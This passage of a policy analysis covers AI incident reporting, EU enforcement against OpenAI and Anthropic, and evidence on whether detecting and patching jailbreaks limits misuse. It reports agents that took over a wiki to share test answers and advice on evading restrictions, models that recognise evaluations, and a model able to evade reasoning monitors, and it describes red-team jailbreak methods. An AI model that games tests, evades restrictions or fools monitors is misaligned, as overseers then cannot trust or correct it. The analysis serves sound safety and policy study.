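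### Proposals to widen the reporting rules

A second OpenAI incident, the takeover of the dormant German wiki, made the gap in American law more obvious. Researchers revealed in September that thousands of the company's agents had left about 18,000 messages there, exchanging answers to test questions and advice on evading their restrictions, according to The Star's *EU probing OpenAI agents' takeover of German site* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that no US law required OpenAI to disclose the takeover.

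OpenAI acknowledged that the industry should already have agreed on standards for reporting such events, and promised a disclosure framework within weeks. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, the watchdog that had accused OpenAI of breaching SB 53 in February, told Fortune that voluntary disclosure has its limits. Johnston would prefer to expand existing laws so that the public learns of the next incident, whichever company is involved. OpenAI's approach could start sooner and cover events that legislators haven't anticipated. But a company that writes its own disclosure rules can decide that an embarrassing event falls outside them, and its framework wouldn't bind its competitors.

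Arnold and Llerena describe in more detail how a law might change. They would require reports of stolen models and loss of control even when nobody has been hurt. More generally, they would base the duty to report on how much officials can learn about risk from an event. A developer would report an event if it was unexpected, indicated advanced capabilities in biology or cyberattacks, or exposed a failure of safety or security.

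This change would also matter for misuse. The company in the earlier example owed California no report on the user of 9 March. Under the change, it would probably have had to file one, because that user had got past both the refusals and the classifier on a dangerous subject. The authorities would then learn of a weakness while there was still time to warn other developers.

The main risk of a broader reporting duty is that companies will look less hard for problems they would then have to report. Arnold and Llerena suggest setting minimum requirements for risk assessments, so that companies can't avoid reporting by skipping the assessment. They would also let companies combine and anonymise some reports. If a full report would interfere with the repair, a company could first send a simple notice and supply the details once it had dealt with the incident.

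They also want officials to have the power to ask follow-up questions. Their questions for OpenAI include how it detected the breach, how long detection took, how long it then took to contain the damage, and whether its monitoring had identified the problem. Officials would need to ask much the same questions about a safeguard against misuse.

Arnold and Llerena note that Article 78(5) of the AI Act lets the Commission and EU countries share information with countries outside the EU under confidentiality agreements. American officials could therefore learn from the EU about an incident involving an American company. Some US state laws, by contrast, restrict the sharing of what states learn from companies' assessments of internal use, which is where incidents like OpenAI's occur.

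### The Commission's questions

The Commission contacted the two companies informally in July, made its first formal requests in late August, and was reportedly preparing formal investigations by early December.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Main subjects |
|---|---|---|
| 24 August | The AI Office sends its first formal requests to model providers | Security, outside evaluation, monitoring after release; copyright |
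| 7 September | The Commission confirms that OpenAI has reported the wiki incident | OpenAI's remedial measures |
| 9 October | The AI Act's scientific panel holds a special meeting | Loss of control, monitorability, self-improving AI |
| October | Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, names OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients of requests | The summer's breaches and the risks of their models |
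| By 24 November | The Commission asks both companies for more details | Number of incidents, effects in the EU, changes in safety practice |
| 4 December | Bloomberg reports that formal investigations are in preparation | Possible failures in risk assessment |

The August requests came a few weeks after the breaches but covered more than those incidents. Virkkunen explained them in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission asked how developers protect their models from theft, how much access they give outside evaluators, how they handle outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor the use of a model after its public release. Some providers did not receive these questions because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with them.

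The question about monitoring most directly concerns reactive safeguards. It shows that the AI Office considers them part of a developer's duties, but not how much weight the office gives them. A company could answer that it rereads every conversation within a day, and the office could still find that the company's filters were too weak on the day of release.

If a provider ignores a formal request, the Commission does not fine it immediately but can send another request. The provider risks a fine if it doesn't answer that one either. The documents are titled "Simple request for information", but Mätzler, who represents model providers in the EU, found them more complicated than the title suggests.

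After the wiki incident, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said that incident reports were "not just a tick-box" and that companies had to be precise about the measures they planned to take, according to Reuters' *OpenAI has sent EU incident report on hijacked German website, Commission says*. The Commission did not say when it received OpenAI's report, so outsiders can't judge whether the company filed it without undue delay. The agents had been active in the spring, and The Next Web notes that OpenAI's leadership knew of the incident for weeks before the company spoke publicly.

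Outside researchers found the takeover, which OpenAI's monitoring had missed. Hennis points out that one of the monitoring methods listed in the Code, searching public forums for patterns of use, was well suited to finding it. A developer will have to explain why it missed something that a listed method would probably have found, and the same would apply if criminals were sharing a jailbreak on a public forum.

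In October, the European Commission focused more openly on the two companies. It says the scientific panel met on 9 October to discuss loss of control, the difficulty of monitoring new models, and AI systems that help improve themselves. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that Virkkunen told the panel the security questions covered whether models run in environments they can't break out of.

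Virkkunen then confirmed in an interview that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese firms were among the companies that had received requests, according to Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026). Constantin, citing Euronews, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office considered the documents insufficient.

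In November, the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how each company had changed its risk assessment, security and safety practices in response. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). OpenAI had said that monitoring the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra was harder and less reliable. If that trend continues, it will weaken any safeguard that depends on reading a model's reasoning, including those meant to detect misuse by customers.

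### Are the companies under investigation?

Press reports referred to an investigation before the Commission did. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described the Commission as investigating both companies in October. But when Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal proceedings could begin that month or slip to January, a spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the answers. Stanciuc's report of 6 December describes the same position.

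A request obliges a company to provide information, while formal proceedings can end in a fine. In return, the company can see the Commission's file and respond in writing to its preliminary findings, under the rules reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. A decision would therefore probably take months, even if proceedings opened in December.

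Some people think the Commission should move faster. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, the organisations The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell, urged EU leaders to ensure full enforcement. They want the Commission to follow its requests with any further steps needed, from model evaluations to fines and removal from the market. They also object that the strictest duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, and ask the EU to build the capacity to verify those declarations.

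That objection applies strongly to reactive safeguards. A company can tell the Commission that it has patched a weakness, but only someone who attacks the patched version can confirm that the patch works. The AI Office has the power to run such tests. If the Commission had "only sent requests" by December, it hadn't yet used that power on these two companies.

The Commission also has reasons to wait. It doesn't yet know how the courts will interpret the research exemption, and losing its first case could limit its authority over tests for years. The companies reported their incidents to the Commission early, and a quick fine might persuade others to report less.

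### Does fixing the problem end the case?

The Commission has expected companies to explain their repairs and has kept pursuing cases after repairs were made. Its spokesperson asked for precise details of remedial measures, and its November questions covered what the two companies had changed. After OpenAI's report on the wiki, the Commission was still "looking into" that case and in contact with the company, according to The Star.

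If the Commission adopts the theory Bloomberg described, it will judge the companies mainly on how they assessed the risks before their tests went wrong. Later improvements can't change that assessment, but they might reduce the fine or make further measures unnecessary. As Wilson Sonsini notes, withdrawal is for serious cases, and the Commission would struggle to justify it over a weakness the provider had convincingly fixed.

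One remark by Virkkunen suggests a stricter attitude. She told the interviewers in October that if a company says its system is very dangerous, it should not put it on the market. Read literally, this would leave little room for releasing a dangerous model and relying on detection. But she also suggested that such warnings might be part of companies' marketing. The Code applies a different test, under which a model that can break into networks may be very dangerous without safeguards and still pose an acceptable risk if only vetted security firms can use it. Her remark indicates political pressure for more caution before release, but a company could not be fined for failing to follow it.

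The Commerce Department's action in June also offers limited guidance. The government removed Anthropic's models to prevent future use by adversaries, so it was evidently not content to wait for misuse and respond to each case. Because the action concerned one group of users and two models, developers can't infer from it whether officials would accept account closures and patches as a response to ordinary crime.

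A direct ruling on a misuse safeguard would require a different kind of case, in which a customer misuses a model that is on the market while the safeguards meant to stop that customer are switched on. The espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 met these conditions, but Anthropic detected it almost a year before the Commission could enforce Article 55.

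## What evidence could show that detection and patching are adequate?

A developer would have to measure how much help a determined abuser gets before the developer closes the account or patches the flaw, and show that this help is too little to enable serious harm. Researchers have described how to do this, but the published results cover only parts of the method and deal far more with blocking harmful requests than with what happens after a block fails.

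### Turning red-team effort into an estimate of risk

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) give the fullest worked argument in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*. They describe a hypothetical developer whose model could, without safeguards, help a novice cause large-scale harm. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, distinguishes this situation from an easier one, in which a developer can argue that its model lacks dangerous capabilities. A developer that can't make that argument has to show that its safeguards keep the risk low.

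The imaginary developer trains its model to refuse, checks customers' identities, and runs classifiers on every request and answer. It also bans repeat offenders, pays outsiders who report jailbreaks, and retrains the model and classifiers every 24 hours on the jailbreaks it has found.

To test detection and patching, experts first write a set of harmful requests that covers the steps of a plausible attack. A red team, people paid to attack the developer's safeguards, then tries to get the model to answer them. The developer scores each answer from 0 (useless) to 1 (as helpful as the unprotected model's answer) and plots the number of requests each red-team member fulfils against the time they spend.

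Testers who keep losing their accounts to bans spend less time looking for jailbreaks, so the developer lets them keep their accounts. It tells them when they would have been banned and adds a time penalty to their score. A second team sets the penalty by measuring how long it takes to get a new account past the identity checks.

The next step is to estimate how many attackers would put up with the delay. Clymer and colleagues calculate the yearly risk as

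R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here *a* is the number of attempts a year and *D* is the damage from a successful one. The function *f(t)* describes how much time attackers are willing to invest, and *p(t)* is the chance of success after time *t*. The developer calculates R for a world with the safeguarded model and for a world without it. The difference is the "uplift", the risk the model adds.

Safeguards change *p(t)*. Suppose an attacker makes Q harmful requests a day and needs r answers. Without safeguards, getting those answers takes r/Q days. If getting r requests past the safeguards takes another E(r) days, the attacker reaches the same chance of success only after r/Q + E(r) days, and some attackers will have given up by then.

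This example applies the formula to invented numbers. Twenty people a year attempt an attack that needs 90 answers, which takes 30 days at three answers a day. Of those who persist to the end, one in ten succeeds. Daily patching forces each attacker to find 30 jailbreaks, and each jailbreak takes a working day to find. The developer also bans each attacker 15 times, and each new account takes two days to obtain. The safeguards therefore add 60 days to the original 30.

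| Situation | Days needed | Attackers who persist | Successes a year | Added by the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No model available | 120 | 5% | 0.1 | None |
| Model without safeguards | 30 | 50% | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| All safeguards work | 90 | 10% | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Patches fail, so one jailbreak lasts | 61 | 25% | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| New accounts take no time | 60 | 25% | 0.5 | 0.4 |

If the developer's limit is 0.2 added successes a year, it may release the model only if both the patches and the bans work. Reactive safeguards account for nearly all of the delay in this example, so a safety case can in principle rely on them.

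Detection and patching still depend on prevention, because frequent patching can't make up for a poor filter. Each patch delays the attacker only for as long as it takes to find the next jailbreak. If weak classifiers let the attacker find one in an hour, 30 patches add less than four working days of delay instead of 30, and the added risk returns to about 0.4.

### Is a month fast enough?

In the safety case, the developer releases the model only if the estimated risk is below the limit. After release, its red team keeps working, searches the internet for new jailbreaks and buys them on black markets. If the estimated risk is heading over the limit, the developer corrects the problem within a month by improving its safeguards or, in an extreme case, restricting access.

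A month's delay is short enough in a simulation by Clymer and colleagues, though it is much longer than the eleven days one company took to patch its classifier. In the simulation, attackers start at random times, and a universal jailbreak, one that works on almost any request, suddenly defeats every safeguard. Attackers who are already partway through keep their progress and speed up. With the example settings, three months pass before the yearly risk crosses the limit, because even an attacker with unrestricted access still has weeks of work to do.

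The result depends heavily on its assumptions. Clymer and colleagues call the choice of a month arbitrary and describe their model as a toy with highly uncertain parameters. They consider only novices who have less than $30,000 and need at least two weeks for an attack. A state-backed group like the one behind the 2025 espionage campaign would have more money and skill, and might need the AI model only for a few hard steps. Clymer and colleagues also say the case is hard to make where a few requests can cause significant harm, and they leave fast attacks as an open question.

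The evidence for the response time is weak. The safety case supports its claim that the developer will correct problems within a month by citing the developer's own policies, which are promises and don't show that the developer can meet that deadline. Clymer and colleagues suggest in a footnote that developers rehearse their response before release, and the timings from such drills would be much better evidence.

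The safety case depends on the model behaving in tests as it does in ordinary use, an assumption that has become harder to defend since 2025. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, relays OpenAI's finding that its November model showed more signs of recognising evaluations than the model before it. A model that can tell a red-team exercise from real use might refuse more firmly in the exercise, which would lead the developer to overestimate how long its safeguards delay an attacker. Clymer and colleagues dismissed this possibility partly because they thought a model was unlikely to have goals that would lead it to help a novice attacker. That still seems reasonable, but the tests now need to check whether the model behaves differently when it recognises an evaluation.

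### What the experiment on patching found

Daily patching helps only if a patch stops more than the exact wording it was built from. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a developer, instead of relying on a perfect defence, could see a few successful attacks and quickly block the whole family. It took this approach after noting that no defence had achieved complete protection, and that attackers had publicly broken even advanced ones within hours of release.

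The researchers tested six kinds of jailbreak on three language models, including GPT-4o, each with a classifier that screened incoming requests. For each kind, they showed the defence a few successful attacks. A second language model then wrote 1,000 imitations, and the defence learned from those. The researchers then attacked again, first with new examples of the same kind and then with altered versions that the defence had never seen.

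Retraining the classifier worked best of the five methods. After a single example of each kind of attack, the success rate of the original attacks fell by a factor of more than 240, and that of altered versions by a factor of more than 15. Another method, which filtered requests by text patterns, did well against the original attacks but much worse against altered ones. All five methods increased refusals of harmless requests, though retraining did so only slightly. The test may understate that increase for retraining, because the classifier had been trained on harmless requests of the same type as those in the test.

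These are large effects from very little information, and they suggest that patching does far more than block individual phrases. But a fifteenfold reduction still leaves a persistent attacker with good odds. If a jailbreak worked half the time before the patch, an altered version would work about 3.3 percent of the time afterward, and someone who made 35 independent attempts would have a 69 percent chance of at least one success. Blocking the account after a few failures would lower that figure, which is a reason to test patches and bans together.

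Peng and colleagues also assumed that the developer can always recognise a successful jailbreak afterwards from the answer, although recognising one is the hardest part. The company in the earlier example needed two days to notice the split question, and it might never have noticed a more careful user. The experiment measures how well a patch works once the developer knows what to patch, but not how long it takes to find out or how much the first attackers obtain in the meantime. Peng and colleagues themselves name timely detection and the type of threat as conditions for relying on this approach.

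### How safeguards have held up since

Government testers have found safeguards easy to break, though less so than before. Clymer and colleagues cite joint American and British tests from 2024 in which existing models proved highly vulnerable to jailbreaks. In December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute reported finding universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. Its experts needed about ten minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in one model, and more than seven hours in another released six months later.

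Seven hours is a large improvement but still less than one long working day for an expert. How much protection it gives depends on how long the jailbreak lasts. If it keeps working, the attacker spends the seven hours once and can then ask anything. If the developer finds and patches it daily, the attacker must spend seven hours again every day, as in the table above. A safety case therefore needs both the institute's figure and the time a jailbreak survives in use, which has to come from the developer.

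OpenAI has published some evidence that its patches last. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it retested known jailbreaks. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that earlier cyber jailbreaks and systematic variations on established attacks produced no working exploits on the benchmark OpenAI used. But automated searches for new techniques found other jailbreaks that got the model to help with exploits. OpenAI says it put mitigations in place and is still testing them.

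One part of that search used computing equivalent to an estimated 200,000 hours, or about 23 years, on a single A100 chip. OpenAI clearly looked hard, but we can't tell from this figure how long an outside attacker would need. The searchers could read the model's reasoning and OpenAI's internal safeguard policies, which made their work easier than an attacker's. OpenAI did not publish how many jailbreaks the search found, or when it found them. Four private red-teaming firms found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria, even though they could see which layer had blocked them.

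Such results may not hold for the next model. Mowshowitz notes that in November, OpenAI reported regressions in jailbreak resistance for GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, and adjusted what both would refuse. Training a new version can undo earlier patches, so a developer has to rerun the tests to show that they still work.

Outside testers found one such weakness and saw it fixed. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, received early access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October. When OpenAI switched off its separate biological classifiers for the test, an early variant of the model rarely refused requests about evading biosecurity screening. The *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) records that SecureBio delivered preliminary findings on 30 October and received updated configurations on 6 November. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied a variant that refused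 every request on that test.

The repair apparently took about a week, with a cooperative tester explaining the problem and no customers at risk. Versions with the full production safeguards refused the requests throughout, so the classifiers compensated for the model's weakness until OpenAI fixed it. The episode is some evidence that OpenAI can repair a reported weakness quickly and that separate layers can compensate for each other's failures, but not that OpenAI would have found the weakness unaided.

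### How developers divide the work

OpenAI gives reactive safeguards different roles depending on the harm. For biological weapons, it expects a novice to need repeated, tailored help over many steps, so it worries less about a single answer that gets past one layer. It relies on "refusals, blocks, and bans" to create friction for ordinary users. The safety case uses the same reasoning, that delay makes attackers give up, but OpenAI has published no estimate of the delay.

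The blocking is mostly preventive. A fast classifier flags conversations about biology or cybersecurity, and a slower model then checks them and blocks answers that break the rules. For higher-risk uses, another classifier monitors the model's internal activity while it writes. If that activity suggests harmful output is coming, the system pauses the answer until a second check clears it.

Account enforcement comes next. Accounts that cross a risk threshold may get a deeper automated review and sometimes a human one. OpenAI can then monitor an account more closely, restrict it, or close it. It can also switch a suspicious account to a stricter version of the model's behaviour, which refuses most cyber requests that could serve either attack or defence. Detection can therefore improve prevention for a particular user even when OpenAI isn't certain enough to ban them. Business customers can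 attach an identifier to each of their own users, but because this is optional, it only partly closes the gap described earlier for products that hide their users.

Anthropic also puts blocking first. When it launched Claude Fable 5, it said that the model's cyber abilities could cause serious damage without safeguards. It therefore sends questions on some topics to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. Because users with legitimate questions still get some help, Anthropic can divert a broader range of questions. It did so for biology, where Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, describes the range as sometimes comically broad.

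Users of Fable 5 must also let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days, so a user who spreads a dozen questions over three weeks would still be visible in the records. OpenAI, by contrast, has kept its promise to some customers not to retain their data, which limits detection as described earlier.

Classifiers matter more when the underlying model is more likely to help with misuse. In its system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that the model cooperates with misuse, and accepts claims of authorisation that it can't verify, somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5. Fable 5.1 is the same model with classifiers added. A developer that relies on classifiers in this way should test them as if the model would answer almost any request.

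Both companies publish detailed results on refusals, but neither of these launches included a figure for how long an abusive account stays open. OpenAI describes a round-the-clock rapid-response programme and a process for "rapid remediation", but doesn't state a target time. OpenAI's November outline, *Managing frontier AI risk*, lists alignment, sandboxing, blocking safeguards and monitoring as its main protections and covers incident response separately.

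### Why OpenAI released a model it rated "Critical"

GPT-6 Astra is the most demanding case so far. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could no longer rule out "Critical" cyber capability in the model, which was still in development (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). A Critical model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. By 1 September OpenAI had concluded that Astra met that threshold, and it released the model two days later.

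OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) requires safeguards that "robustly prevent" malicious people from using the model for severe attacks. For harmful actions the model takes on its own, it relies first on good alignment, but also requires safeguards that can detect and contain what goes wrong. OpenAI did not claim that catching attackers afterwards would be enough to address misuse.

The justification consisted mainly of preventive measures. OpenAI delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened them. Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, against 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI first gave a small group of testers access to the most advanced cyber features, as Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) also reported. It supplemented these measures with detection, threat disruption and rapid response.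 OpenAI concluded that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm.

The jump from 59 to 91.5 percent overstates the improvement somewhat, because attacking models had written the test requests to defeat earlier GPT models, which made low scores for those models likely. Half of the requests came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used in training, which makes Astra's score more credible. The test also left out the separate classifiers, so the 8.5 percent failure rate applies to only one layer of the system. The same rate would be alarming for the system as a whole.

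Restricting access probably prevents more misuse than reactive measures do. Astra completed 2.4 percent of a set of tasks that involved writing a working exploit with the ordinary safeguards, and 92 percent with Daybreak Blue, OpenAI's programme for vetted defenders. The safeguards therefore block nearly all of this work for most users before any reactive measure is needed. They mostly don't block it for vetted users, so OpenAI depends on having chosen the right people and on noticing stolen accounts. It requires individual members of the programme to turn on stronger account security.

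OpenAI's capability tests show why it could not have relied on detection alone. Working without human guidance, Astra found unknown flaws in a browser and built a working exploit in 29 hours. That version of the browser lacked some of the protections in the public release, and Astra took another 12 hours to adapt its attack to that release. It also broke through the defences of an operating system within 12 hours. Weekly log reviews would miss either attack while it was under way. The three days that the company in the earlier example needed to close an account would also be too long, as would the month in the safety case.

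OpenAI's leaders based their decision on an internal report, but the company published only a summary, so outsiders can't check the reasoning that connects the test scores to the conclusion. The summary also contains no estimate of the remaining risk. Readers learn that the safeguards are stronger than before, but not whether they are strong enough for a model that is also more dangerous.

The second gap is in monitoring, which OpenAI has said is harder with Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that the model could, under adversarial conditions, evade monitors that read its reasoning. This mostly weakens monitoring for harmful actions by the model itself. The misuse filters read the conversation, which the user can't hide in the same way. But if an agent works for 40 hours on a task described in innocent terms, its reasoning may be the clearest sign of what the task is for.

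### The figures that are missing

Neither company has published results from the planted-account test described earlier, in which testers pose as ordinary customers without the reviewing staff knowing. The test should run for days or weeks to resemble real abuse. Records of real bans can't replace it, because they leave out everyone the developer failed to catch.

The test should continue after the first ban and the first patch. Ban statistics have known weaknesses, since people return under new accounts, some of the banned were innocent, and the harm may already have happened. A tester who loses an account should try to open another, and a second group should attack each patch to see how long it holds. The test should measure times and amounts, such as the median number of harmful answers before an account is closed and the time to closure in the slowest tenth of cases, because an average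 can look good even if the most skilled abusers stay active for months.

The number of trials limits what such tests can prove. If a developer plants 100 accounts and catches all of them in time, it can be 95 percent confident only that it misses fewer than about 3 percent. To show with the same confidence that it misses fewer than one in a thousand, it would need to plant roughly 3,000 accounts and catch them all. That many trials may be feasible for fraud, where an automated tester can imitate a criminal for a few hours, but nobody will run that many for a biological attack that takes a skilled person weeks.

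The evidence will be strongest for frequent, moderate harm and weakest for rare catastrophes. For fraud, a developer can combine planted accounts with real cases and see whether victims' losses fall. For weapons, it must rely on estimates of attackers' patience and skill, and the safety case also takes most of these from expert opinion. Clymer and colleagues recommend cautious assumptions to allow for this, but warn that too much caution would cause false alarms and burden companies needlessly.

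### Two regimes that already regulate patching

Legislators have already regulated other products that need constant repair. In the United States, section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has set cybersecurity conditions since March 2023 for new medical devices that contain software and can connect to the internet. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, covers most other connected hardware and software. Its reporting duties have applied since 11 September 2026, and most of its other provisions will apply from 11 December 2027.

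| | US medical devices | Cyber Resilience Act |
|---|---|---|
| Before sale | Reasonable assurance that the device is secure; a plan for finding and fixing later weaknesses; a list of software components. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews these | Risk assessment; secure design and default settings; no known exploitable vulnerabilities. Most manufacturers assess themselves |
| After sale | Regular patches for known unacceptable weaknesses; patches as soon as possible for critical ones | Free security updates without delay during a support period, normally at least five years |
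| Fixed times | None in the statute for a patch | Warning within 24 hours of learning that someone is exploiting a weakness, fuller notice within 72 hours; none for the patch itself |

Both regimes accept that manufacturers will sell products with undiscovered flaws, and both allow a sale only if the manufacturer can patch the product. But the ability to patch can't replace security at the time of sale. An insulin pump with no password would fail even if its maker promised a quick update.

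The European rule on known vulnerabilities is stricter than anything in the Code of Practice. It might be applied to the company whose testers found in February that one determined attempt in fifty got through. If the testers had identified a particular method that worked, it would surely count as a known exploitable vulnerability, and the company would have to block it before 1 March. A general failure rate fits the rule less well. An engineer can usually remove a specific flaw from a program, whereas OpenAI considers it likely that some universal jailbreaks will exist for any model of this type. Prohibiting any known failure rate would therefore effectively prevent companies from releasing such models.

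US medical device regulation handles remaining risk more flexibly. In 2016 guidance, the FDA distinguished controlled from uncontrolled risks to patients. For uncontrolled risks, it said it would not enforce certain reporting duties if the manufacturer told its customers within 30 days, fixed the weakness within 60, and belonged to an organisation that shares information about threats. The manufacturer loses this leniency if the weakness is known to have caused a death or serious injury. A similar rule for AI could reward fast repairs of weaknesses that nobody has yet exploited, without giving the same leniency to repairs made after serious harm.

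Pumps and routers, like cars, take longer to fix than a hosted model, which again favours reactive safeguards for AI. A hospital may take months to install an update, and some devices never receive one.

The comparison breaks down because someone who jailbreaks a model can keep the information it gives them. An attacker who exploits a flaw in a pump needs the flaw to be there at the moment of the attack. Installing a patch can't undo any deaths the attack has already caused, but it protects later patients from attacks through that flaw. Someone who jailbreaks a model may need the flaw only once. The user of 9 March still has the answers about pathogens, and the company's patch gives no protection against what that user already knows.

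Cyberattacks fall in between. If a criminal gets a model to write an exploit for a browser, patching the model doesn't disable the exploit. The browser's maker can disable it by fixing the browser, but only if the maker learns of the flaw and users install the update. When Astra found such flaws in testing, OpenAI reported them to the software's maintainers. After real misuse, the model's developer could do the same only if it still had records of which flaw the criminal had found.
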